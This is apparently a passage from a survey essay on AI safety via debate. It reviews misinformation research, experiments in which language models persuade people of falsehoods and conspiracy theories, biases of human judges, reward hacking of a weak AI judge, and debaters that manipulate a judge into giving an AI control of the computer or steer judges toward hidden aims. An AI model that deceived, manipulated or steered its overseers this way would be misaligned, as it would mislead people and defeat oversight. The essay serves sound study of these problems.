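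The same paper proves that no rules could do much better if they treat human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without examining how they reach them. To be right at least 90% of the time about an argument like Alice's, Bob and the judge together would need verdicts on at least 820 of the 1,024 steps. A better protocol would have to use something more, such as Alice's own limits or some known structure in human judgment. The researchers think it implausible that a protocol could do better by reading human judgment like computer code.

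Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. They replace the debate with a single AI that has to prove its answer to a weaker checker. One of their methods works for calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human verdicts are wrong, because the checker can then rely on spot checks. They consider this a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes would change deserves little weight. The newer debate protocols need similar robustness, so it isn't obvious that a second debater is worth adding. A second debater may still be useful because debaters can develop their argument as they go, while the single-AI method needs the whole calculation specified in advance.

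## Bullshit asymmetry and research on misinformation

Building an obfuscated argument takes some skill, but most everyday falsehoods take none, and many succeed anyway. This is probably the most common reason for doubting that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini expressed this doubt in the adage that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched a political talk show on which Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attacked each other.

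Brandolini didn't measure anything, and his law has easy counterexamples. Mathematicians can quickly dismiss most bad proofs of famous conjectures, including ones that may have taken years to write. There is also a selection effect. Most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it. The nonsense that people spend time refuting has already caught on, often because it suits what its audience already believed, so it is unusually hard to get rid of.

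The effort needed to refute a claim also depends on the audience. If someone argues that carbon dioxide can't warm a planet because Mars is colder than Earth and has an atmosphere that is more than 90% carbon dioxide, one sentence is enough for a listener who knows how thin that atmosphere is and why this matters. Anyone else needs a short physics lesson. Mathematicians can dismiss a bad proof quickly partly because they are talking to other mathematicians. The judge in a debate is usually more like the listener who needs the lesson, so the adage seems closer to the truth here than the counterexample.

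Still, a factor of ten doesn't refute the central claim as long as Bob can make the extra effort. It matters more for how long the debate needs to be. A two-sentence lie that needs a twenty-sentence reply will go unrefuted if the judge stops reading after ten sentences.

The adage also assumes that the person refuting a claim cares about the truth. Someone willing to answer bullshit with more bullshit has no extra work to do, and a trained debater could learn to respond that way.

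### Falsehoods that nobody answers

Everyday evidence comes from settings that differ from the debate game in several ways.

| | Social media | Typical correction experiment | Debate game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers a falsehood | Whoever bothers to | The researchers | An equally able opponent |
| Who sees the answer | Often few of those who saw the falsehood | Everyone assigned to the correction | The judge, before the verdict |
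| Number of claims | Unlimited | A few, which the researchers choose | As many as fit into a fixed number of short statements |
| Price of one exposed falsehood | Often nothing | Nothing | The debate |

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reported in 2018 that false news travelled faster than true news on Twitter. *Combatting rumors around the French election* cites a count of 391 fact-checking projects in 105 countries in 2021, up from 44 in 2014, but fact checks can only help people who see them.

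This finding doesn't carry over to the game, because a judge has to hear both sides before ruling, so a lie can't win before it has been answered. But training reinforces the statements that win debates, much as Twitter users spread the stories that appeal to them. If some kinds of falsehood appeal to people for reasons that have nothing to do with truth, training could reinforce those too, provided they still appeal to the judge after Bob has replied.

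### Repeating a claim

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then rated a mix of new and repeated statements two and four weeks later. They rated the repeats as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

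Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimate that repeating a statement raises ratings of its truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

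Repeating herself should help a liar much less in a debate than on social media, partly because a debate of six statements gives her only three. A judge also considers from the start whether each statement is true, and this seems to matter a lot. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of only 0.10 on perceived truth when participants had to judge truth at the first exposure, and they couldn't reliably distinguish this from zero. The effect was 0.42 when participants did an unrelated task instead. This protection seems to fade after about two days, but a judge can give a verdict before then.

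Repeating a false statement can even make people believe it less. When people first encountered a statement with a cue that it was false, such as feedback or a speaker known to be unreliable, they later rated it as less true than new statements, by 0.18 standard deviations. A plain label made no reliable difference, though only five of the estimates concerned labels. The researchers controlled the cues in these studies, whereas in a debate "that's false" comes from Bob, who wants to win and can also say it about true statements.

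Bob also has to mention a lie to refute it, and some researchers feared that this would make the lie more familiar and so more believable. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, tried and failed to reproduce an experiment that had found such a backfire effect, so Bob can probably quote Alice's lies without making them more believable.

### Corrected falsehoods that linger

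A falsehood can keep influencing people who know it is false. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual way to test this. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early message suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracts it. The researchers then ask questions like "what could have caused the explosions?" Many participants still mention the flammable liquids, even though they remember the retraction. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually makes people rely on the false message less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

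This continued influence seems to be small on average. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that the corrections had removed the whole effect. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the falsehood several times, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction came late. They worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood.

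Bob can reply on the next turn, so delay is much less of a problem in the game than in ordinary life. He can't speak for Alice, but he may get her to contradict herself, which might have some of the same effect. The instruction to the judge also helps, because a judge who still half believes in the flammable liquids can rule against the debater who made them up. Continued influence therefore carries over in part, and it is most dangerous when the judge goes by an overall impression of the two answers instead of asking who said something false.

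*Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives a common explanation for why falsehoods linger. People want an account of events that makes causal sense, and they often prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. A good correction therefore gives the real cause of the event. Debaters in the 2018 game have to state an answer at the start, so an honest debater usually has an alternative to offer. But sometimes the honest answer is that nobody knows, and then the honest debater is asking the judge to give up a complete account for an incomplete one. Lies may therefore be unusually hard to beat on questions where debaters ought to admit ignorance.

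### How much a correction achieves

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, analysed 65 studies of attempts to correct misinformation. The overall correlation between receiving a correction and believing the falsehood less was 0.35, which they call a moderate influence. Corrections after the falsehood worked better (0.38) than warnings in advance (0.16), which is encouraging for debate because debaters reply to each other's claims. But corrections worked less well for politics (0.15) than for health (0.27), and much less well for falsehoods already in circulation (0.14) than for ones researchers had invented for an experiment (0.48). A lie that Alice makes up during a debate resembles the invented falsehoods, but one she picks because the judge already believes it resembles those in circulation.

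In a later study, *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were unsuccessful on average. After fixing some coding mistakes, they estimated the effect at 0.11 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from combining two different measures. Some studies measure how far belief falls after a correction, and others measure how much of the false belief remains. The meta-analysis counted the first as positive and the second as negative, then averaged them. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost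 as negative gives an average of zero, even though the diet had an effect.

Simmons reanalysed the data and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 of the misinformation's effect remained. Simmons warns against citing even these figures because the studies differ so much. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) put the correction effect at 0.39 and say they never suggested that corrections have no effect. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed, so the true figure may be lower.

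Chan and Albarracín defend the average as a measure of whether the correction or the misinformation wins. Debate raises a similar question, but the average can't settle it, because the verdict depends on what the judge believes at the end. To adapt an example from Simmons, suppose Alice claims that eating ants cures COVID, and the judge rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right.

| | Before the debate | After Alice's claim | After Bob's correction | Winner |
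|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who doubted the cure | 20% | 60% | 40% | Bob |
| Judge who was nearly undecided | 40% | 80% | 60% | Alice |

In both cases, the correction lowers belief by 20 points and leaves 20 points of the lie's effect in place, so the average is zero. Yet Bob wins one debate and loses the other. A partial correction is therefore enough for some judges and useless for others, unless the judge follows the rule that a debater caught in one falsehood loses.

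According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. This finding applies almost unchanged to debate, where Alice can state a falsehood in one sentence but a one-sentence denial is a weak reply. It supports Brandolini's point about the length of good refutations.

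In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) had people rate ten statements containing common myths about COVID-19. Infographics from the World Health Organization made the myths less credible, but the benefit shrank if people saw misinformation afterwards. In a debate of fixed length, a liar who speaks last can also present misinformation after the correction. Giving Bob the last word protects only against Alice's lies, but Bob may be the liar.

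### AI persuaders without an opponent

Most of this research used fixed texts, while a debater can adapt to what the other side says. Conversational AI can also adapt, so experiments with it are closer to the debate game in this respect. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief on a 100-point scale before and after. About nine in ten of the theories were false in the first three experiments.

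| Model | Change in belief after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

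Models that could lie were on the whole about as good at arguing people into conspiracy theories as out of them. But large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. When the researchers told a fifth model, GPT-5.2, to promote the theories, it mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points.

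The experiments don't test the central claim, because the model had no opponent to refute it. They are evidence against a simpler idea, that the truth is so much easier to argue for that even a single adviser whose only goal is to be believed would usually tell it. This seemed to hold for handwritten digits, but it clearly doesn't for conspiracy theories. If debate is to favour honesty on such questions, it must do so mostly because the opponent refutes false claims.

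The correction stage was more encouraging for debate. After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is a good result for refutation, but no debate judge will be told who lied, as these participants were. A fairer test would also have given some participants a dishonest "correction" of an honest conversation. If that worked equally well, the experiment would mainly show that the second speaker wins.

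*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compares true and false answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. Across the trials where an assistant's past accuracy couldn't reveal the answer, language models changed the minds of people who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. In the final round of the one experiment that included human persuaders, they succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood.

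The researchers estimate that the models' advantage grew with the listener's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer to about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. It arose mostly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade otherwise. This is a problem for debate, which is meant for questions where the judge doesn't already know the answer. The truth may start with almost no advantage on those questions, and any advantage it gains has to come from the opponent.

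Models sometimes conceded that they were defending a falsehood even without an opponent. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Over all the questions, the models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 in which they defended the truth. But for the last experiment, the researchers dropped the questions with the most concessions and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which conceded in none of 702 conversations. Human persuaders in that experiment conceded in 6.4% of theirs. Relying on a model to concede when it defends a falsehood therefore seems to be a poor safeguard with newer models.

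Outside the debate game, the person who has to answer a persuasive AI may also be outmatched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaders moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly recruited people did. The study didn't compare true with false content, but it shows why an equally able opponent matters. When a human fact-checker loses an argument to an AI, we learn little about what a second AI could have done.

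### The Gish gallop

A debater can also exploit Brandolini's ratio to win, by making so many weak or false claims that the opponent has no time to answer them all. People call this a Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish, who was known for it.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models about 707 political issues. Of the strategies tested, which included storytelling and moral appeals, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

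The claims also became less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy.

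Under the 2018 rules, Bob needs to expose only one false or misleading claim. By Brandolini's adage, a false claim that takes one sentence to make might take ten to refute well.

| False claims by Alice | Her sentences | Bob's, if he must answer everything | Bob's, if one flaw is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

With twenty false claims, Bob needs only half as many sentences as Alice, and he can choose her worst one. The rule therefore defeats the gallop as long as the judge follows it, but it doesn't make a single lie quicker to refute. Alice does better to tell one lie that takes a long time to refute than twenty that can be refuted quickly. Stalling with doubts that take many turns to answer is a version of the same tactic.

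The figures from Hackenburg and colleagues show how much the rule could change. In the conditions they estimate to be the most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, giving an opponent between six and seven errors to attack. The average conversation in their experiments contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one error. Training against an opponent who looks for such errors should push debaters to make fewer claims and check them, which would also remove the advantage a liar gets from making many claims.

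The rule can also hurt honest debaters, because they make mistakes. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its claims were false. Each conversation had about a dozen substantive claims, so there was roughly one false claim in every two conversations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* includes the question of whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Models defending the correct answer repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high, but the right figure is about 0.04. A liar could point to that error and win with a false answer. Honest debaters would need to be much more careful than these models were, or judges would have to distinguish errors that matter from those that don't.

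A liar can also mislead without making false claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate information, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two fifths of the standard model's effect. The effect was smaller partly because the model didn't really argue for the theory in some conversations. In those where it did, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It picked suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they seemed to support a false conclusion.

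In the reasoning experiments, by contrast, persuaders misled people without saying anything false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But the experiments didn't penalize false statements, so persuaders had little reason to avoid them. A debater who loses whenever the opponent exposes a falsehood has a strong reason to switch to statements that are true but misleading.

The 2018 rules also let Bob win by exposing a misleading statement, but people find it hard to agree on which statements are misleading. When two of the researchers coded the same conversations for misleading statements, their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the lowest for any category. Their agreement was this low even though they knew the right answers and could read the whole transcript at leisure. Bob would have to supply the missing context and explain why it changes the conclusion, which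 is the kind of long reply Brandolini complained about. The judge would then have to decide without knowing the right answer.

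## Whether the judge holds up against skilled persuasion

Bob may find a short, correct refutation of Alice's lie and still lose because the judge doesn't recognise it as one. Training rewards debaters only for winning the verdict, so they can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. Irving and colleagues doubted from the start that people would always judge well enough, and researchers have since measured some of these weaknesses.

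### Arguments for what the judge already believes

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one believes its conclusion rather than whether the conclusion follows. "All birds lay eggs, hens lay eggs, so hens are birds" is a bad argument, since the same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. It is easy to accept because hens are birds.

Suppose the judge wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds, and Alice opens with that claim. Bob replies that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't act on viruses. Alice knows both statements are true and doesn't dispute them, so the debate never returns to them. But if the judge doubts that viruses cause colds, Bob loses over a point that neither debater disputed. Irving and colleagues worry about this because a debate follows only one line of argument.

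*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares AI debate with consultancy for people judging claims about COVID-19. Among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptical judges, who most needed correcting, benefited less from debate, although it reduced their overconfidence.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. If judges drop a bias once someone points it out, debaters learn to point biases out and the judges become less biased, but if judges like to hear their bias confirmed, debaters learn to confirm it. Debate may therefore work only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and make things worse when they are below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and the threshold may vary so much between questions that even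 strong judges often fall below it. In a 2018 talk, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness", since a clever judge with bad motives could also make debate worse.

Carro and colleagues found a similar split when they instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about a topic. Judges with the true belief became more accurate after a debate in all five commercial models tested. Judges with the false belief improved in three models and got worse in two. Their accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with GPT-5.2. However, a model may keep a belief because it was instructed to, which is different from a person refusing to give one up.

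### Several judges, better judges and better instructions

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Bias is therefore a worse problem than carelessness. An essay on debate theory, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also separates the two. Asking people often enough removes random noise from their answers, but a debate method must remain safe even when people are systematically wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors.

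Carro and colleagues tested whether voting makes people more accurate at judging AI debates about science and technology. After the debate, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, majority votes 62.5%, and votes weighted by each judge's confidence 65.3%. Discussion among the judges didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Small groups can't gain much from voting. Three judges who are each right 61.3% of the time would reach only 66.7% by majority vote, even if their mistakes were independent.

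Another remedy is to give better judges more weight. Irving and colleagues cite research that partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. They also suggest training judges and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Instructions might help too, since people do better on science tests when asked for knowledge instead of belief. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, as two studies found that it affects belief bias and a third did not. In one experiment, strong negative emotions reduced the bias.

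Skilled debaters would also try to influence the judge's biases. This helps if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, and does harm otherwise.

Machine learning researchers mostly lack the background to study human judges, so in 2019 Irving and Askell called on social scientists to find out how well ordinary people judge debates, whether training helps, and whether someone who judges well in one subject also judges well in others. Their model was research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals do, and they hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

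A method of picking good judges needs testing on questions with known answers, just as debate itself does. There may also be too few good judges for training, since Askell couldn't rule out that it would need tens of millions of short human interactions. A model that predicts the good judges' verdicts could stand in for them, but debaters could then exploit the model's mistakes as well as the judges'.

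The appeal is still relevant. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which Irving co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, calls the human judgments behind alignment training "strikingly under-examined". It lists obstacles including biased judgment, limited attention, and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise.

Liu and colleagues did one experiment of the kind that Irving and Askell wanted. In the debates about detective stories, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions relied on information the reader had seen early, some contained logical fallacies, some added empty jargon, and some were simply longer. The debaters had instructions not to invent facts. Across all four techniques, rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. No single technique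 had a statistically significant effect, so the experiment doesn't establish which ones worked.

Only 30% of participants could later identify the rewritten side. Of those, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. This is encouraging, because in a debate Bob could tell the judge about Alice's fallacy. But Liu and colleagues left the other side's text unchanged, so nobody replied to the new tactics. The result therefore shows that judges are vulnerable, but not how much an alert opponent could protect them.

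The experiment may also understate the danger. Liu and colleagues discarded rewritten debates that failed to sway any of six AI judges, but this is mild selection compared with training a debater on thousands of verdicts.

Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to focus on such evidence might help, although people who do so unprompted may just be better judges.

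### Proofs in words the judge doesn't know

Even an unbiased judge may not understand the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice, one of the debaters, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob, the other debater, answers that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters continue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference.

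The judge may then be able to check the inference by its form, as with the free functor. Alice also can't keep rejecting earlier statements, because by saying where the *first* mistake was, she committed herself to everything before it.

Irving and colleagues expected this procedure to leave readers uneasy. It is unclear how well people check inferences about things they don't understand, and a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. For instance, a judge who doesn't know a word can't easily notice that its meaning has changed between two steps. The dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates used such ambiguity even with judges who understood basic terms like "iceberg". Computers can check fully formal proofs, so the difficulty is greatest in subjects where nobody knows how to write arguments formally.

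Length causes a similar problem. In a debate of 100 statements, a judge might understand any three in a row but lose track of the whole. In theory this can be enough, as it is for the amateur who checks a game of Go, but people who judge this way may make more mistakes. Irving and colleagues don't mind if debaters admit that the judge can't follow, but they are much more worried that a misleading argument will lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

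### What a strong search finds

Training a superhuman AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues admit this and reply that other AI systems can also learn to fool whatever rewards them, which is true but not very reassuring about debate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, developed this worry in a comment on Richard Ngo's essay *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). The essay drew on the theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for winning arguments. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that writes sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. He assumed that everything else goes well, so the AI wants only a high rating for its next sentence and can't seize control of the ratings.

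Yudkowsky still expected it to go wrong. People evolved to tell good arguments from bad ones while listening to persuaders about as clever as themselves, so he saw no reason for this ability to withstand much cleverer ones. An AI that writes better-rated sentences than a person could must be searching harder for high ratings than a person does. He argued that if it searches hard enough, it will find sentences that get high ratings because the rater's judgment has failed.

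His numerical example treats each rating as the sentence's true value plus an error. Ratings are measured from the average, so an ordinary sentence scores zero. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve. If they have equal variance, a sentence that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance of the true value, a sentence that scores 11 has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 10.

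These numbers alone don't show that searching harder is harmful. A sentence with a score of 22 would have an expected true value of 2, so the highest-scoring sentence is still the best choice. Yudkowsky accepts this. Searching harder becomes a problem when the rating is much less reliable for some sentences than for others.

To see why, suppose that the error normally has the same variance as the true value, but that for one sentence in a thousand its variance is 100 times as large. Almost all sentences that score 3 have the normal error variance, and their expected true value is 1.5. Almost all sentences that score 11 have the larger error variance, and their expected true value is only about 0.1. A stronger search finds sentences with higher scores, so it can end up with sentences that are barely better than average when a milder search would have found good ones.

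Yudkowsky compares this to early search engines. Pages that often used the word "omelet" usually had omelet recipes, until advertisers started filling their pages with it. The word had been a reliable sign of a recipe only on pages that nobody had designed to exploit that link. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research. Optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

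However, the person in Yudkowsky's example hears from only one system. In a debate, Bob can reply to Alice's argument, and if its appeal depends on a huge error, he should want to point that out. This helps only if the judge can follow his explanation, and the weakness that made the error persuasive may also prevent that. Bob is also searching for the judge's weaknesses, just as Alice is.

### Raising the limit or shrinking the steps

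Ngo agreed with the argument and took it as a reason to work on debate. Having an opponent should help people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. Ngo expected this to fail eventually, but hoped that by then debate would have helped researchers find a method that scales further. Ngo had no strong intuitions about whether this hope was justified.

The reply assumes that useful work becomes possible before judgment fails, and that developers stop in time. Stopping in time may be harder, because the ratings keep rising even when they are no longer informative.

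*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* supports the idea that a judge can withstand more skilled persuasion when the persuader has an opponent. A model learned to solve mathematics problems for a weaker, fixed AI judge. Without an opponent, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With an opponent, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but one more round of debate made up for this. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with an opponent, about 75% compared with 73%. The judge was a model, so the experiment can't show how much persuasion a human judge can withstand.

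Training the AI only to a human level and running many copies might also avoid the problem. But a commenter pointed out that human-level ability may be a much narrower target for training than getting top ratings by breaking the rater.

William Saunders suggested having people judge arguments one step at a time. If an AI wrote a mathematical proof this way, and the person rating each step couldn't see the earlier ones, Saunders would not expect the ratings to become unreliable. A harder proof needs more steps, but not necessarily more complicated ones. Debate might work on any question if debaters could divide their arguments similarly. Saunders thought it was hard to know whether they could, but worth trying.

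The advantage is that a debater can't gradually win the judge's trust or build up a misleading impression. But many arguments are hard to divide into smaller claims. A debater arguing against interviewing Eve might say that a person who left two jobs in a year is unlikely to stay. The judge would find that hard to assess without knowing why she left, and the claim is hard to break down further.

Saunders also has to assume that people seldom misjudge a single step, even when a debater has chosen it to fool them. If a judge wrongly accepts only one false step in 10,000, a debater with 50,000 independent false steps to choose from has a better than 99% chance that at least one would get past the judge. The search Yudkowsky worries about can therefore happen within a single step, unless the opponent can expose the trick.

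### Short statements as a guard against manipulation

A misaligned AI could talk the judge into a dangerous action, such as running a program that gives the AI control of the computer, which would be worse than winning with a bad argument. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to persuade the judge to do this. If statements are short, the manipulative debater needs many of them, and its opponent can win by pointing out the manipulation.

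In the online discussion of the proposal, Wei Dai objected that the argument assumes Bob will know about any weakness in the judge that Alice exploits, notice that she is exploiting it, and convince the judge before the attack works. Nobody knows whether Bob can do this for every human weakness.

Irving and colleagues also hoped to spot successful manipulation early, such as by noticing that a debater suddenly wins every time it speaks first. Wei Dai replied that the debater might win only on questions where it could disguise the manipulation as a normal argument. For example, a judge prone to conspiracy theories may be vulnerable only on questions about history or current events. Irving and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that early detection fails if the first successful attack frees the AI.

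Christiano told Wei Dai that he wasn't convinced by debate as a defence against such attacks. The paper's wording was a compromise among its three authors, though not far from his own view. He thought short sentences help but don't fix the problem.

An opposing debater is also less of a safeguard if both debaters would take control of the judging when they could. One proposal is to seal the judge in a room and end the debate when the judge leaves. Nothing the judge does afterwards can change who won, so debaters can't improve their result by persuading the judge to run a program outside the room. But sealing the room doesn't stop them from persuading the judge to give a false verdict.

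In early runs of the training experiment with the mathematics problems, which had no word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but sometimes kept the critic from explaining a point clearly enough. The researchers think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A word limit is easy to choose once one knows that the judge favours long answers, but some of a judge's weaknesses may be unknown.

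### Correct verdicts in the service of another aim

Holland and colleagues show that a debater may be pursuing an aim of its own even when the judge recognises every refutation, no false claim survives, and the verdict is correct.

In one example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked about. Several pieces of accurate evidence would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater picks those that hint at poor maintenance. The debater deserves to win and does, but the judge may leave with a view about maintenance that the opponent never had a reason to challenge.

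Even a bare answer can carry a message of this kind. Suppose a program is asked to find a marked box in a warehouse, and both halves of the warehouse contain marked boxes. The program can return a marked box every time, and so always answer correctly, but if it searches one half more often than the other, an observer can learn something from its choice that has nothing to do with the request. Similarly, an adviser asked for one good restaurant in a town that has ten can name a good one every time and always favour the same owner.

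Holland and colleagues also calculate how far a debater can shade a long series of probabilities to suit its other aim. Larger shifts reveal more but are easier for the opponent to catch. Shifts below a certain size hardly affect the debater's chance of winning, so it does best to make the largest shifts that still let it expect to win.

They prove this only for shifts smaller than about 0.04 percentage points, even for the calculations least sensitive to error. The amount the shifts reveal grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift size. With shifts this small, the debater would need something like six million rounds to reveal most of what it could, which is too many for any person to read. The bridge example seems more worrying in practice, because choosing between two pieces of evidence can reveal a lot at once.

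Their check for persistent leanings lets the opponent challenge the average of many recent reports, where honest errors tend to cancel out but a constant lean does not. Under this rule, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Checking longer stretches of the debate exposes smaller leans but requires more work from the judge. A debater forced to make its shifts ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many rounds to reveal as much, because the amount revealed per round is proportional to the square of the shift. But the check is designed for a constant lean and needs known human judgments to compare the reports with. These may not exist for a choice of evidence about a bridge.

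The central claim can therefore be true without making debaters honest in the everyday sense. A debater couldn't win with falsehoods but could still try to steer the judge, which people expect an honest adviser not to do. The 2018 rules offer some protection, because the winner is supposed to be the debater who says the most *useful* true thing. If Alice recommends a good restaurant for the owner's sake, Bob can win by recommending a better one, but not if his alternative is only equally good. And if the bridge really is unsafe, Bob won't win by pointing out that Alice is hinting at poor maintenance unless the judge penalises her for it.

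## What debates in ordinary language show about the claim

The 2018 proposal left tests in ordinary language to future work. Apart from the physics debates at OpenAI, the main tests date from 2022 onwards. In most of them, one debater has to defend the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is also the honest debater's win rate.

The relevant measure is how much a debate improves the judge's accuracy. An honest win rate above 50% doesn't by itself support the central claim, because the judge may already know the answer. If a judge is right 75% of the time both alone and after a debate, the honest side wins three debates in four, but the debate hasn't made the judge more accurate.

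### Stories the judge cannot read

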